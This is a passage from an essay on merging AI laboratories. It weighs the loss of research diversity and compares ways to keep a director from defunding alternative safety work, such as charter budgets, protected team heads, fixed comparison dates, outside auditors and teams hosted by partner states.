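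A single laboratory could also do more work in parallel. Suppose five companies have 100 units of compute each, and each uses 90 on method A and 10 on something else. A merged laboratory could put 300 units into A, more than three times what any one company did, and still have 200 left. That is enough to give four other methods 50 units each instead of 10, which would make some experiments possible that weren't before.

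Past cases give little reason to expect leaders to use the extra capacity this way. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and competitors needed about a year to catch up. Managers still refused the Superalignment team's requests for machines that year. Anthropic accepted its delay in a much closer race. Two companies can't settle the matter, and OpenAI's leaders may have felt less secure than they looked, but a lead clearly doesn't guarantee that leaders will use spare capacity this way.

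Google has already tried consolidation on a smaller scale. In 2023 it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and a year later it put all its model-building teams under DeepMind. It wanted to develop advanced models faster, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI consolidation continues as DeepMind takes the reins on generative models*. Before the merger, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google invented the transformer, while DeepMind was best known for programs that learned games by trial and error. A merged laboratory can still pursue two such different lines of work, but leaders who merged it for speed will find it hard to justify paying for both.

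When there are several labs, researchers can also leave for a rival or start their own. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead similar work, and Sutskever and LeCun each founded a company. If their old employers were wrong to withdraw support, work done elsewhere may show it. Forethought's draft treaty would remove that option for research that needs large training runs.

Amodei makes a related argument for competition in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Amodei writes that once a few people have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing that Anthropic improves its competitors, but the mechanism is plausible. A researcher could use the same pressure to demand protected time for exploration,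 but only if at least two laboratories are hiring.

Government funding would bring its own deadlines. A minister who has spent a billion euros on a laboratory will want something to announce before the next election, and negative results are hard to present as a success. A national laboratory would also have foreign rivals. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so the director of a merged American laboratory might feel as rushed as the head of any AI company does now.

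For exploratory diversity alone, these arguments count against consolidation unless somebody other than the director can enforce the protections.

### When time is short

Some people think powerful AI will arrive so soon that any delay is too harmful. Amodei favors slowing down but rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would have to wait for its benefits. A director who shared these concerns might consider work on B dispensable.

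The strength of this objection depends on the arrangement. Collecting private estimates before a meeting takes an hour. Two teams kept apart for four weeks can both keep working, though they may duplicate some of each other's work. A 10% quota would delay A by about five weeks a year if progress is proportional to compute, and by less if extra machines bring diminishing returns. Reserving a third of all compute would delay it by about 17 weeks, which could be most of a six-month lead over China. A director who fears losing that lead has a good reason to choose a small quota, but a much weaker reason to have none.

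Short timelines should also change which alternatives the director protects. If the important decisions will come within a year, a method that needs three years to produce convincing results can't affect them, but one that could do so in six weeks still can. AI agents may finish some of those shorter experiments in days. The director could protect several quick tests and drop the slowest ones or leave them to universities.

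People also disagree about whether leaders should accept the deadline. Lifland argues that making the risks of advanced AI very small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. If development did slow that much, a laboratory would have time to test alternatives thoroughly, and settling early on the wrong safety method would be a far worse mistake than finishing a few months late.

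### Commitments that a director can't easily break

If the director may want to suspend a protection, someone else has to be able to stop that or at least find out about it. The table compares five ways to arrange this.

| Device | Who could override it | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Budget set by charter | Members who can amend the charter, or a director who reinterprets it | Everyone, if the published wording changes, but perhaps only B's team if the machines never arrive |
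| Team head whom the director can't dismiss | The board that appoints the head, or a director who withholds staff and machines | The whole laboratory would notice a dismissal, but perhaps only the team would notice a shortage |
| Fixed comparison date | The director, by deciding early, postponing the comparison or changing the test | Everyone who knows the date and the test |
| Outside auditor | Whoever hires the auditor and sets the scope of the audit | The board, and the public if the report is published |
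| Teams hosted by partner states | The host government, or whoever controls the chips and shared models | The host government, almost immediately |

A charter's strength depends on its wording and the rules for amending it. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) shows that founding documents can change quickly, although a mission statement is much vaguer than a budget. A useful clause might reserve at least 10% of machine-hours every month, on chips as new as the main program's, for teams that don't work on the main method. Such a clause would have exposed a shortfall like the Superalignment team's within a month. The members should also need more than a simple majority to change it. The United States, which has 52% of the votes in Forethought's draft treaty, could amend the clause alone under majority rule, but not under a two-thirds rule.

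Protecting the head of B's team from dismissal isn't enough if the director still controls the compute. Sutskever had about as much status as a researcher could have, and his team still couldn't get the compute it wanted. The head should have a separate budget as well as a secure job, much as NASA's engineering authority has its own funding. A head who is protected from dismissal might keep pursuing a method that has clearly failed. A fixed term of, say, three years would limit this problem, and the board could end the term early for misconduct but not for disagreeing with the director.

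Fixed comparison dates take little effort and are easy to check. If the director has promised to compare A and B on June 30, using a test that both teams have seen, the whole staff will know if the comparison doesn't happen. The director could still make the comparison meaningless by moving B's people to A in May, so the rule should also fix each team's staff and machines until the date. Anthropic's 14-day wait is similarly simple, but outsiders can't tell when employees start using a new model, so they depend on the company or someone inside it to report a breach.

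Outside auditing is being tried out under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and technology executives signed in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of controls in the accord. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the terms amounted to "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

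In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

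The accord also doesn't define who can be an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap still matters because a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit.

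Even a strict safety audit wouldn't protect B, because a laboratory can have excellent safety controls while pursuing only one approach. An auditor would have to check who used which machines. If A's team borrowed B's machines in six weeks of the year, an auditor who inspected four weeks chosen at random would have a 40% chance of catching it, and one who inspected twelve would have an 81% chance. The computers can record every hour automatically, so it would be simpler to let the auditor and B's team read the full log. Amodei wants the law to require evaluators who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and they could also notice pressure that doesn't appear in a log.

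If a government owns the laboratory, it shouldn't also choose the auditor. The director of national intelligence leads the task force that agreed on the accord's dates. That arrangement may be acceptable for overseeing private companies, but if the same officials ran the laboratory and had promised the president a result by spring, they would have little reason to hire an auditor likely to recommend waiting. A legislature or a group of partner states could appoint the auditor instead.

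Staff also have to be free to report a broken promise. The people who told Kahn about the missing compute stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticized it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the paperwork. Laws that protect staff who report safety dangers probably wouldn't cover a complaint that B got 2% of the compute instead of 10%, so the charter would have to protect such complaints.

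Having each partner state host a team offers the strongest protection, because a director in one country can't easily close a building in another. The host government pays some of the staff and would hear about missing machines within days. Independent management helped the Livermore weapons laboratory survive its early failures in a similar way. But a host still needs chips and may need access to a shared base model. If the United States supplied both, it could stop B by withholding them. The agreement could require the United States to deliver the chips in advance and let the host keep them for the full term.

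This arrangement could also produce several copies of the same program. Each government may want its team to work on whichever method looks most prestigious, so the members would have to assign each team a different method before choosing the sites. If seven countries each hosted a team with an equal share of the compute, each team would have only about 14%, so the members might also have to let the teams take turns using one another's machines for larger tests.
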